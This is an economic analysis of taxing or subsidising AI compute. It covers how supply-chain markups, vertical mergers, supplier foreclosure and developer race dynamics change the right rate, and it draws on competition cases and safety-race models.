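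AI developers can use less compute by writing more efficient code or using smaller models. Suppose that engineering work costing 40 can replace one unit of compute. The supplier then can't charge more than 40 per unit, and the developer sells 30 units at a price of 70. A merger raises output by 10 units, instead of the 20 it would add if developers couldn't replace compute.

Substitution has a larger effect on the tax itself. While the firms are separate, a compute subsidy of up to 40 has no effect on output, because the developer's only alternative still costs 40 and the supplier raises its price by the full amount of the subsidy. A tax of up to 20 comes entirely out of the supplier's margin and prevents no harm. After a merger, there is no margin between the two firms to absorb the change, so the same subsidy or tax changes output at once. A compute tax that had only raised revenue could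 therefore begin to reduce compute use after a merger.

A merger also encourages developers to replace some engineering with compute, because the merged firm faces compute's production cost. If the harm depends on the amount of compute used, it can then grow faster than the benefit to customers. The threshold of 50, below which the merger raises welfare, applies only when compute and engineering are used in fixed proportions.

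### Fixed fees and purchase commitments

Two firms can avoid a double markup without merging if they agree on a better contract than a single price per unit, for example a two-part tariff, in which the buyer pays a fixed fee plus a price for each unit. In the example, the supplier could charge a fixed fee plus the production cost of 20 per unit. The developer would then face the same cost per unit as a merged firm and sell 40 units. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 would leave both firms at least as well off as a single price of 60 per unit.

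The right tax under this contract is 2h - 80, the merged-firm rate, although neither firm owns any part of the other. The right tax depends on the price that the developer pays for one more unit of compute, so ownership is a poor guide for a tax authority.

Kwoka and Slade argue that competition authorities should therefore credit a merger only with what it achieves beyond what a feasible contract could, such as one with fixed fees, quantity discounts or minimum purchases. But contracts don't always work as well as a merger. Kwoka and Slade cite a study by Phillip Gayle of agreements between airlines to sell seats on each other's flights, which found that the agreements did not fully remove the double markup when the airlines also offered competing flights of their own.

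Long purchase commitments like Anthropic's can also have the same effect as a merger. Suppose the developer promises to pay for 40 units at a price between 40 and 50 each, whether or not it uses them. Using any of those units then adds nothing to its costs, so it sells all 40. Output is the same as under a merger, and both firms again do at least as well as before.

The developer responds quite differently to a new tax, however. The fortieth unit still adds 20 to revenue, so a tax on use of up to 20 wouldn't change output during the contract. To reduce output below the committed amount, the government would have to set the tax at 2h - 60, which is 20 higher than for a merged firm. At h = 60, the tax is 60 instead of 40. The extra 20 is the production cost, which the developer ignores because it has already promised to pay it.

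Once the contract expires, the firms would choose a smaller commitment, and the higher tax rate would then be too high. With commitments of seven to ten years, the transition could take much of a decade. The developer might also resell its unused capacity. Using a unit would then have a cost again, the forgone resale price, so a lower tax would be enough.

### Subsidies in an AI supply chain

Compute also improves the quality of AI services, which the running example holds fixed. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies this case. In the paper's model, one provider owns both a general AI model and the computers that run it. Two competing firms pay the provider to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own specialised data) and pay again each time a customer uses the result. The firms first choose how much data to use, which determines quality,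 and then set their prices.

The government pays a fraction of the provider's compute cost for fine-tuning. The provider lowers its fine-tuning price, the firms use more data, and quality improves. Consumers always gain, but Qian and colleagues find that the gain exceeds the public money spent only when compute and data preparation are both cheap enough. When either is expensive, the firms add little data in response to the subsidy. Even when costs are low, the subsidy must stay moderate, because a high rate leads the firms to fine-tune so much that public spending grows faster than the benefit. Parts of the paper's policy discussion reverse the cost condition, but low costs favour the subsidy in both the formal result and the abstract.

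The provider always gains from the subsidy. The firms that buy from it can lose if compute is expensive, because better services attract more use and the provider responds by charging more for each use. The supplier in the running example similarly raises its price to capture half of a subsidy, but here the provider discounts one service and takes some of the money back through another.

These results don't show whether a subsidy raises overall welfare. The cost test of Qian and colleagues omits the profits of all three firms, which makes subsidies look worse. It also omits any harm to third parties and the extra cost of raising public money, which makes subsidies look better. Because their analysis treats the provider and its customers as separate firms, it doesn't establish how a merger would change the best subsidy. A merged firm would have no reason to raise the charge for internal use,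 which suggests that more of the subsidy might reach consumers.

### When the supplier can change the form of its price

A supplier that charges in more than one way can also get around regulation. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. Each domestic firm that adopts AI pays a fixed access fee and a usage fee for each unit. The monopolist typically raises the two fees until firms are just willing to adopt. A higher access fee lowers the usage fee that firms will accept, and vice versa.

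If the government caps only one of the fees, the monopolist raises the other and recovers at least part of its profit, so Athey and Scott Morton conclude that the government may need to regulate both. In the two-part tariff described earlier, moving profit from the unit price to a fixed fee was a clear improvement, because the number of developers didn't change and the fee didn't affect how much they sold. A cap of 20 on the price of compute would have doubled output. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms can enter the market freely, and a higher access fee means that fewer do, which leaves customers with fewer products to choose from. If the access fee is as large as the other fixed costs of entry, the market supports half as many firms at any given level of national income.

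A compute subsidy could have the same problem. If the government subsidises use and leaves access fees alone, the supplier may take much of the subsidy by raising its access fee, without changing its price per unit. Existing developers would still use more compute, but new ones would find it harder to enter. How serious this is depends on whether the supplier can tailor the access fee to each developer, because the same fee that takes only part of a large developer's profit could keep a small one out of the market.

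Foreign ownership also changes the government's objective. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the fees leave the country, so the government doesn't count the monopolist's profit as part of national welfare. Their remedy is to regulate the fees, but the same reasoning also changes the tax in the running example. Suppose the merged firm is foreign and all its customers and the people it harms live in the taxing country. At h = 10, the best national policy is a tax of about 33 instead of a subsidy of 60. Customers would pay about 17 more per unit, and the firm would absorb the other half of the tax. The country gains more from the extra revenue than it loses from the lower output, but total welfare, including the firm's profit, falls.

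## Suppliers that compete with their own customers

When a cloud company merges with an AI developer, other developers that rent compute from the merged firm depend on a supplier that profits when they lose customers. The supplier therefore has a reason to foreclose them, either by refusing to serve them or by giving them worse terms than its own developer gets.

### How foreclosure differs from a high price

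A supplier that owns no developer may also charge a high price, but it has no reason to favour one customer over another. In the running example, an independent monopoly supplier would charge two equally able developers the same price, 60, for compute that costs 20, and the developers would together sell 26.7 units.

Suppose the supplier owns one of the two developers, and the other can buy compute only from that supplier. The developers compete as in Cournot's model.

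1. At a compute price of w, the rival sells (120 - 2w)/3 units and the integrated firm sells (60 + w)/3. A higher price therefore moves sales from the rival to the integrated firm.
2. The integrated firm earns ((60 + w)/3)² from its own service and (w - 20)(120 - 2w)/3 from selling compute.
3. The sum is highest at w = 60, and at that price the rival buys nothing.

The integrated firm sells 40 units, the same as a monopolist would. Its price for compute is 60, the same as the independent supplier's, but its own developer gets compute at 20. An authority that looked only at the price of 60 would miss the foreclosure.

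If the rival can buy compute elsewhere at a price of 40, the integrated firm matches that price and total output rises to about 47. The optimal tax or subsidy rate on all compute also changes.

| Price of compute to the rival | Rival's output | Total output | Right rate at h = 10 | Right rate at h = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no other source) | 0 | 40 | -60 | 0 |
| 40 (another source at 40) | 13.3 | 46.7 | -35 | 10 |
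| 20 (supply at cost) | 26.7 | 53.3 | -25 | 20 |

*An integrated supplier and one rival developer. Outputs are without a tax. Negative rates are subsidies.*

Foreclosure cuts output, so it affects the optimal tax rate in the same way as any other increase in market power. Without a tax, foreclosure raises welfare compared with supply at cost if the harm exceeds about 33 per unit, because the output it prevents would do more harm than good. A government that forces a supplier to open its data centres to rivals may therefore need to raise its compute tax at the same time.

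The complete refusal in the first row depends on the two services being identical. Suppose instead that an extra unit of one service lowers the price of the other by only half as much as it lowers its own. The supplier then charges about 59, almost the same price as before, but the rival sells 11 units. The rival brings in customers that the integrated firm would not have reached, and the supplier earns a markup on them.

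Partial ownership leads to a milder form of foreclosure. Suppose the supplier has a 27% share of one developer's profit and no share of the other's, and it can charge them different prices. It does best by keeping the price at 60 for the outsider and lowering it to about 56 for its partner. The outsider's sales fall from 13.3 to 11.9. The partner's discount grows with the supplier's stake, but the outsider's price stays at 60 even at full ownership. Foreclosure can therefore consist entirely of discounts to a partner, which are harder to object to than a price rise.

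The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that some AI developers received significantly larger discounts from their cloud partners than certain advertised discounts. Other large customers also negotiate discounts in private, but the report did not study those, so it does not show whether partners got a better deal.

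### Vouchers for independent developers

A government that wants more competition in AI might subsidise compute for independent developers only, for example through vouchers. The supplier can take part of the subsidy by raising its price.

Suppose the rival gets a subsidy of 20 per unit and has no other source of compute. The supplier raises its price from 60 to 68, so the rival's net cost falls by only 12, to 48. The rival now sells 8 units. The integrated firm sells 4 fewer, and total output rises from 40 to 44. The government spends 160. The supplier's profit rises by 80, which is more than the 64 that the rival earns.

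The targeted subsidy may still be worth paying. At h = 10 it raises welfare by 112, or by 64 if raising a dollar of public money costs society $1.30. Getting the same 4 extra units by subsidising everyone's compute would cost the government 352 (8 per unit on all 44 units), and most of that would go to sales that the integrated firm would have made anyway. But the cost of the targeted subsidy rises quickly, and it is cheaper than the general subsidy only for up to 10 extra units of output. Reaching the best output of 70 would take a targeted subsidy of 150 per unit and cost 9,000, compared with 4,200 for a subsidy on all compute.

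The result changes if the rival can also buy elsewhere at 40, and it then depends on where the rival can spend the voucher.

- If every supplier accepts the voucher, the integrated firm can't raise its price above 40 without losing the customer. The rival's net cost falls by the full 20, and total output rises from 46.7 to 53.3.
- If only the integrated firm accepts the voucher, it can raise its price to 60. The rival still pays 40 after the subsidy, output does not change, and the supplier keeps the whole 267 that the government spends.

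A government should therefore let developers spend vouchers with any supplier, and be wary of running a scheme through a single cloud company, even one with an attractive initial price. Even if the developer receives the full subsidy, the scheme may not be good value. At h = 10, the voucher that works everywhere raises welfare by 133 and costs 533. If raising that money costs society another 30 cents per dollar, the added cost is about 160, which exceeds the welfare gain.

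A voucher worth a fixed sum, rather than an amount per unit, gives a developer no reason to sell more if it already spends more than that sum on compute, because the cost of its next unit doesn't change. Such a voucher can still keep a developer in business. In the example with another source at 40, the rival earns 178, which wouldn't cover the 256 training cost from the earlier example, but a voucher worth 200 would make entry profitable. At h = 10, though, the extra output is worth only 178 to society before the training cost, so entry is wasteful unless the new model offers something the existing one lacks.

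These calculations assume that the supplier can always provide more compute. In a shortage, a voucher mostly changes who gets the existing chips. FTC staff quote a cloud company that wrote in 2023 that it was unable to serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. In late 2023, some developers waited months to rent AI chips. More money for the start-ups would have raised prices or displaced other users until the clouds could install more chips.

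### When the right tax exceeds the harm

Taxes also move sales between developers. Simpson shows that, with two Cournot competitors, this shift can make the optimal tax higher than the harm. The two firms sell too little in total, and they divide production inefficiently because the less efficient firm keeps part of the market. If a tax raises that firm's costs more than its competitor's, it loses sales to the competitor, and society saves the difference in production cost.

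The right tax exceeds the harm only if one firm is much larger than the other and the tax increases the larger firm's advantage. A difference in costs alone isn't enough. If both developers use one unit of compute per unit of service, a tax reduces their sales by equal amounts. With the straight-line demand of the running example, the right tax is h - Q*/2, which is always below the harm.

Suppose instead that one developer needs only a quarter of a unit of compute for each unit of service, while the other needs a full unit. Each unit of compute costs 20 and causes harm of 20. The optimal tax is then about 25. Compared with no tax, it cuts the less efficient developer's sales from 21.7 units to 7.2 and raises the more efficient developer's from 36.7 to 40.8. But raising the tax from the textbook rate of 20 to 25 increases welfare only from 2,950 to 2,952. If the harm is 10 instead of 20,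 the optimal policy is a subsidy of about 6.

Simpson also examines which firms would support a higher tax. In his model, at most one of the two firms can profit from it, and only if that firm gains a cost advantage over the other. Under normal demand conditions, that firm prefers a higher rate than the one that is best for customers and producers together. He suggests that regulators could learn something about firms' costs from which firm supports a tax, as long as they don't also adopt the rate it prefers.

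### Whether the rival's cost is real

An integrated supplier has a reason to support a tax on rented compute alone, because the tax would raise its rivals' costs and leave its own unchanged. Simpson's argument supports this tax only if the rival's higher cost is also a cost to society. The argument may seem to apply because the integrated firm is often larger and has the lower cost. But if the rival pays more only because the supplier charges a markup, moving the rival's sales to the integrated firm saves society nothing.

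Suppose compute costs the integrated firm 20 per unit of output, the rival pays 40, and each unit from either firm does harm of 10. A tax of 20 on rented compute drives the rival out, and total output falls from 46.7 to 40. If serving the rival really costs 40, perhaps because its compute comes from an older data centre, welfare rises from 1,911 to 2,000. If serving the rival costs 20 and the other 20 is markup, welfare falls from 2,178 to 2,000. Prices and sales are the same in both cases, so a tax authority would need to know the supplier's costs to tell them apart. In the markup case, if the integrated firm is also the rival's supplier, its profit rises from 1,378 to 1,600, so it would support the tax even though it lowers welfare.

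Some of independent developers' higher costs may well be real. They may use older chips, run smaller jobs that leave machines idle, or need support that an in-house team doesn't. Other costs come from the supplier's pricing. For example, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft charges more for its software when customers run it on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on Microsoft's, according to *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026). Running the software on a rival's machines may cost Microsoft nothing extra. If so, a tax that pushed more customers towards Microsoft's cloud would reinforce the markup.

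### Why a supplier might want its rivals as customers

*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) finds little evidence that the large cloud companies have an incentive to harm AI developers. Cloud computing is profitable, most AI development isn't, and a wider choice of models attracts customers to a cloud. Because the cloud companies don't know which developers will succeed, each would rather support several, including its own competitors, than risk a rival cloud winning the whole market. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave the project support or input, although the views are the authors' own.

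The OECD cites a related argument by Hagiu and Wright that a company strong at one stage of the AI supply chain gains when the other stages are cheap and competitive, because customers then have more to spend on its product. By that logic, a cloud company should welcome many competing models.

Both arguments are stronger when developers can buy compute elsewhere. In the running example, if the rival has another source at 40, the supplier earns 267 by selling to it. Refusing to sell would lose that money and gain nothing, because the rival would use the other source and sell just as much. But if there is no other source, the supplier loses nothing by shutting the rival out.

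Large developers seem to have alternatives. Meyers and Bourreau list the clouds that 13 developers used, and eight of the developers rented from at least two. OpenAI, despite its close ties to Microsoft, signed an $11.9 billion deal with the specialist cloud CoreWeave. Small developers may have fewer choices, since some start-ups couldn't get GPUs in 2023. Moving also takes time. OpenAI began moving its services to Microsoft's cloud in 2019 and, according to the FTC's staff, was apparently still doing so 17 months later. Until a developer can move, its current supplier has more power over the price than one would expect from the number of clouds.

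A shortage weakens the incentive to serve rivals, because the supplier can sell the same chips to someone else or use them itself. The FTC's staff found that one cloud company saw limited risk in building capacity for its AI partner because it could sell that capacity to others or use it itself. A shortage also makes foreclosure hard to prove, since a cloud company with no spare chips has to turn some developers away whatever its motives.

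Meyers and Bourreau accept that the incentives could change. Once the winning models are clear and most customers have chosen a provider, a cloud company may gain more by keeping those customers than by attracting new ones with a wide choice of models. They therefore advise authorities to keep watching the industry but to act only on specific evidence.

### What competition authorities have found

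Besides the risk of foreclosure, the FTC's staff described a risk that a partnership might tie a developer so firmly to one cloud that competing clouds lose a customer they need to grow. The staff said their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), an American law firm, considers the report's significance uncertain because the Trump administration has shifted the agency's priorities.

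European merger authorities have not blocked the partnerships either. According to Meyers and Bourreau, the European Commission concluded that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI did not qualify for review, and the CMA reached the same conclusion about Google's stake in Anthropic. Neither decision shows that the partnership is harmless, because the authorities did not assess its effects. The CMA did examine Microsoft's hiring of key staff from the developer Inflection and found no substantial reduction in competition.

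The authorities have raised more concerns about cloud computing in general. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the British market and that customers very rarely switched, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status, which would let it impose rules on their conduct. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue this for now. It accepted voluntary commitments to make moving data between clouds cheaper and easier, and planned to review progress after six months.

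The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software instead. Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026) reports that the CMA believes the market for AI tools is open now but could close if Microsoft's products don't work well with other companies' AI. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, proposes giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The final decision is due by February 13, 2027.

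In June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, their clouds should count as gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to Pala (2026), in *EU moves to bring Amazon, Microsoft cloud services under tougher competition rules*. If designated, the companies would have six months to comply with rules against treating business customers unfairly. The Commission considers their AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. Microsoft objected that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google's cloud and its Gemini models, according to Maruccia, in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*.

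The clearest action against foreclosure in this supply chain was over Nvidia's 2020 agreement to buy Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also use. British, American and European authorities feared that Nvidia would restrict its competitors' access to those designs, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022. Cases about discounts have been harder to win. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, partly over rebates that it said shut out a smaller rival. A lower EU court annulled the finding on rebates in 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld that ruling in 2024.

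Some researchers want governments to require dominant suppliers of AI infrastructure to serve all customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. China imposed such terms on Nvidia when it approved the company's purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox in 2020. The OECD doubts that the approach suits AI infrastructure, because technology changes quickly and a fair price is hard to define when suppliers spend so much on research and development. A tax authority applying Simpson's result would face the same difficulty, because it would have to decide how much of a rival's compute bill is a real cost.

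## Whether cheaper compute makes developers more careful

The calculations so far have treated the harm from a unit of compute, h, as a fixed number. But developers can use compute to make their models less dangerous, for example by training them to refuse harmful requests. A tax raises the cost of both this safety compute and capability compute, which developers use to build stronger models. If developers cut safety compute more than capability compute, a tax could increase the risk it was meant to reduce, and a subsidy could lower it.

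### A race with two uses for compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice. Several developers compete for one prize, such as being first with a powerful new system. Each buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between capability compute, K, and safety compute, S. Capability compute produces performance, p:

p = B × K^β

B measures how productive the developer is, and β how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. Safety depends on both uses:

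s = A × S^α / p^θ

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% chance. A and α describe how productive safety compute is. The parameter θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A 1% rise in performance lowers s by about θ%, but θ can be negative if a system has to be safe to perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars.

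A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance of all developers, so one with twice its only rival's performance wins two times in three. The prize is worth 1. A disaster cancels the prize and costs each developer d, whoever caused it. If σ is the chance that no disaster happens, a developer's expected payoff is

σq - (1 - σ)d - r(S + K)

Capability compute raises a developer's chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, while safety compute protects its rivals too. Developers therefore tend to spend less on safety than would be best for them as a group. The formula leaves out losses to third parties.

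Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In the first, every developer can cause a disaster independently, so two developers that are each 95% safe give σ = 90.25%. In the second, only the winner can cause a disaster, so σ is the average of the developers' safety, weighted by their chances of winning. The first suits accidents during development, and the second suits a disaster that only the most advanced system could cause.

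### When a higher price makes developers safer

The first claim in Jensen and colleagues concerns two identical developers that pay the same price. A higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 95% (odds of 19 to 1), and developers quadruple both uses of compute. The extra safety compute alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster, but performance also doubles, which divides the odds by 2^θ. If θ is 2, the odds halve to 9.5 to 1, and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 90.5%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 27 to 1, or 96.4%. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel. In general, multiplying both uses by c multiplies the odds by c^(α - θβ).

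Developers also change the mix when the price of compute changes. The paper has no worked example, but one can be built from its formulas. Suppose two identical developers each start with a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster, either can cause one, and each would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. The price of compute then halves.

| | Steep trade-off (θ = 2) | Mild trade-off (θ = 0.5) |
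|---|---|---|
| Change in safety compute | +119% | +81% |
| Change in capability compute | +65% | +106% |
| Share of compute used for safety | 43% to 50% | 26% to 24% |
| Chance of a disaster | 9.8% to 10.8% | 9.8% to 8.8% |

*Effect of halving the price of compute, with α = β = 0.5.*

In the steep case, cheaper compute leads developers to use a larger share of it for safety, but risk still rises because they also build more capable systems that are harder to make safe. In the mild case, both the safety share and the risk fall. A regulator that judged developers by the share of compute they use for safety would be wrong in both cases about whether risk had risen or fallen.

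Suppose a disaster in this example would cost third parties ten times the value of the prize. In the steep case, each extra unit of compute then causes expected harm (h) equal to about 74% of its original price, averaged over the price cut. In the mild case, it prevents expected harm equal to about 39% of that price, so h is negative and the right policy under Pigou's rule is a subsidy. The markups from earlier sections would lower the right rate further in both cases. The model of Jensen and colleagues can't give the complete rate, because performance in it only determines who wins and has no value to customers.

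### How safety scales with compute

Whether compute should be taxed or subsidized thus depends on α, β and θ, and there is little evidence on any of them for severe risks. Jensen and colleagues base the formula for performance on experiments in which neural networks' performance grew as a power of the compute used. They found much less research on safety. Their main example is a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness improved similarly as models grew. This mildly supports similar values of α and β, which would put the threshold near θ = 1. However, the study does not measure θ, and avoiding rude or harmful answers is a different task from keeping a very capable system under control.

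Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also assumes that the accident rate falls as a power of the amount of safety data. In the model, extra safety training does not make the system less useful, and developers can keep adding it as long as it saves them money. But Tsoy limits the analysis to smaller errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

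Much safety work may depend more on people and time than on chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that half of the safety learning at today's level of effort needs no dedicated compute. If so, α is low and a tax is more likely to help. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.5, a higher price improves safety whenever θ exceeds 0.2. Jensen and colleagues exclude this possibility by making compute the only input to both kinds of work, which they justify partly by arguing that developers can adjust their chips more easily than their staff. Gan's figure is also an assumption, so researchers would still need to measure how much safety learning depends on compute.

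### Cheap compute for a single developer

A government could also subsidize compute for just one developer while its rivals pay full price. Jensen and colleagues' second claim is that, if the developers lose anything in a disaster, a large enough subsidy of this kind brings the risk as close to zero as the government likes. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete. It then gains little from more performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety.

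A smaller subsidy can have the opposite effect, since the favoured developer initially uses much of it to race. In the steep example above, cutting one developer's price by half raises the chance of a disaster from 9.8% to 10.1%, and even a 90% cut leaves it at 10.1%. The chance falls below 9.8% only when compute is nearly free, reaching 8.4% with a 99% cut and 6.4% with a 99.9% cut.

With the 99% cut, the favoured developer also uses so much compute that the subsidy costs about four times the value of the prize. If the full price equals the production cost, the subsidy is worthwhile only if a disaster would cost society more than about 300 times the prize. Someone who fears human extinction might accept that, but the subsidy costs too much to be justified by ordinary accidents. These figures depend on the parameter values, but the reversal between small and large subsidies is part of the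 published result.

The result also assumes that the prize is fixed in size. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer strictly holds if developers value better performance for its own sake. In the formula for q, a developer without rivals wins at any level of performance, so it has no reason to improve its system. A real monopolist can gain customers by improving its models.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this motive. In its model, each of two firms develops its technology until it decides to stop for good, and its profits grow as the technology improves. A monopolist would continue as long as the yearly percentage growth in profits from development exceeds the yearly chance of a disaster. If development adds 10% a year to profits, the monopolist stops only when the risk reaches about 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh show that two competing firms never stop earlier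 than this. A single developer is thus at least as cautious as a pair, but a corrective tax is still needed because the developer considers only its own profits, not the harm to everyone else.

### Which developer to help

Suppose the government can afford only a moderate subsidy, such as half the price of compute. In their third claim, Jensen and colleagues compare giving it to the developer that is better at turning compute into performance with giving it to a weaker rival.

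When any developer can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the weaker one if θ is low and to the stronger one if θ is high. At low θ, both developers are willing to invest in safety as long as the race is close. Subsidizing the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. At high θ, safety is so costly that both neglect it. Subsidizing the stronger developer then relieves some of the competitive pressure on it, so it can invest more in safety, while a weaker developer would cut corners even with a subsidy.

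If only the winner can cause a disaster, the stronger developer is the better one to subsidise whenever θ is above -1. A weak developer's corner-cutting matters less in this version because it rarely wins. But in an example where one developer is twice as productive as the other, Jensen and colleagues find that the safest policy at very high θ is to subsidise neither.

An experiment with human players supports the idea that laggards take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choose unsafe development because of the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. But participants in a simple game are only a rough guide to how companies with boards and lawyers behave.

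The fourth claim only partly supports subsidising the developer that cares most about safety. Suppose two developers disagree about A, the productivity of safety compute. The cautious one thinks safety is hard to achieve, and the other thinks it is easy and so spends less on it. If the disagreement is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the cautious developer. If the disagreement is smaller, subsidising the less cautious developer can be safer. If any developer can cause a disaster, the cautious one may not be the right choice even when the disagreement is very large.

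The advice often reverses if the cautious developer is instead the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. In one example, it would lose twice as much as its rival, and subsidizing the careless rival is safer at every value of θ that Jensen and colleagues tried. The careless developer reacts more strongly to competition. If it falls behind, it sacrifices a lot of safety, and the cautious developer may be unable to compensate. If it gets ahead, it has less reason to sacrifice safety, and the cautious developer won't take large risks to catch up. But when safety compute is ten times as productive and capability compute half as productive, the cautious developer is again the better one to subsidize at high θ.

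A government would therefore need to know how safety scales, who can cause a disaster, and whether a developer's caution comes from its beliefs or from what it stands to lose. It might learn some of this from audits. A developer's public statements about safety are weaker evidence, especially if a subsidy depends on them.

### What other race models add

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer and call the results robust observations, not strict mathematical results. For each set of parameter values they chose, they had each developer repeatedly switch to its best response to the other until neither changed. They accepted a claim if it held at every point tested. For identical developers with independent risks, algebra confirms the threshold in the first claim, because the price cancels out of the equation for s at θ = α/β. The main analysis has only two developers, who can't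 enter or leave the race, and each makes a single decision knowing everything about the other.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each developer has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. A developer that is far ahead can be safe and still win, but in a close race each developer has a reason to cut safety a little below its rival's. This is the simplest argument for favouring a leader. But because developers don't choose their capability in this model, it can't show how they would respond to cheaper compute.

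The number of developers may matter as much as the technology. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, and the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

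A compute subsidy would give each firm more resources, so this result adds a second condition to the one in Jensen and colleagues. Even if safety scales well with compute, a subsidy could raise the risk in a crowded race. Subsidies also attract entrants, as the earlier free-entry example showed, and could push the industry past the critical number of firms.

Gan calculates how strongly rivalry speeds up development. In that model, a group of labs that chose one pace together would accept another month of delay if it lowered the accumulated risk of disaster by at least r, their monthly discount rate. A lab racing against others requires a reduction of

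Nr + κ(N - 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. The second is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With Gan's figures for three labs, r is 0.25%, so racing labs require 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times as much as the group would.

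With two labs, the requirement falls to 5.0% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%. These levels come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and are not estimates. When Gan starts from a 25% risk, racing labs require only 1.7%. In this model, a merger between two developers slows the race. A merger between a developer and its cloud supplier leaves the number of labs, N, unchanged and affects the race only through the price of compute, which Gan does not model.

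Gan also finds that labs partly undo safety measures by racing faster. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute would cut the risk from 75% to 54%, but labs would increase the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from customers. If all labs also agreed to slow down, the same safety share would bring the risk to about 4%. Labs would respond similarly to a subsidy for safety compute alone (see the next section).

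In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms slow down without a government rule. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the danger from getting ahead of safety is small, both firms race. If it is large, they can sustain a pace that safety research can match, because each knows the other would respond if it sped up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

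Racing has no direct cost for these firms. A compute tax would add one, which could plausibly move firms near the boundary from racing to restraint, though Fudenberg and Koh do not test this.

A government could also tax unsafe development or subsidise safe development instead of changing the price of compute. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models a game in which teams choose at each step whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money and slow a team down, but skipping them makes a disaster more likely if the team wins. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the findings, both policies can reduce risk, but only the tax can go too far and suppress useful innovation. Both require a regulator that can tell safe development from unsafe development, whereas a plain compute tax does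 not.

Competition can strengthen safety. Tsoy finds that competing firms that build products on the same AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits, because each wants to avoid the losses that accidents cause. The model's provider may invest too little, since it does not receive the full benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but that leading AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. A compute subsidy might therefore make chatbots more reliable and still increase the chance of a catastrophe.

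### When the favoured developer belongs to the supplier

In Jensen and colleagues' model, the party that sets compute prices wants to reduce risk, whereas a cloud company wants profit. They mention discounts such as those in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a way to charge developers different prices, but don't model a supplier that chooses its prices or owns a developer. What follows is inference from their formulas and the running example.

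An integrated supplier already gives its own developer cheaper compute, as a targeted subsidy would. In the running example, the supplier's developer gets compute at the production cost of 20, while the rival pays 60. The table shows the earlier race at these prices. The two developers are otherwise identical, and each is 95% safe when both pay 60.

| Price to the supplier's own developer | Price to the rival | Chance of a disaster, steep trade-off | Chance of a disaster, mild trade-off |
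|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 60 | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 11.4% | 8.2% |

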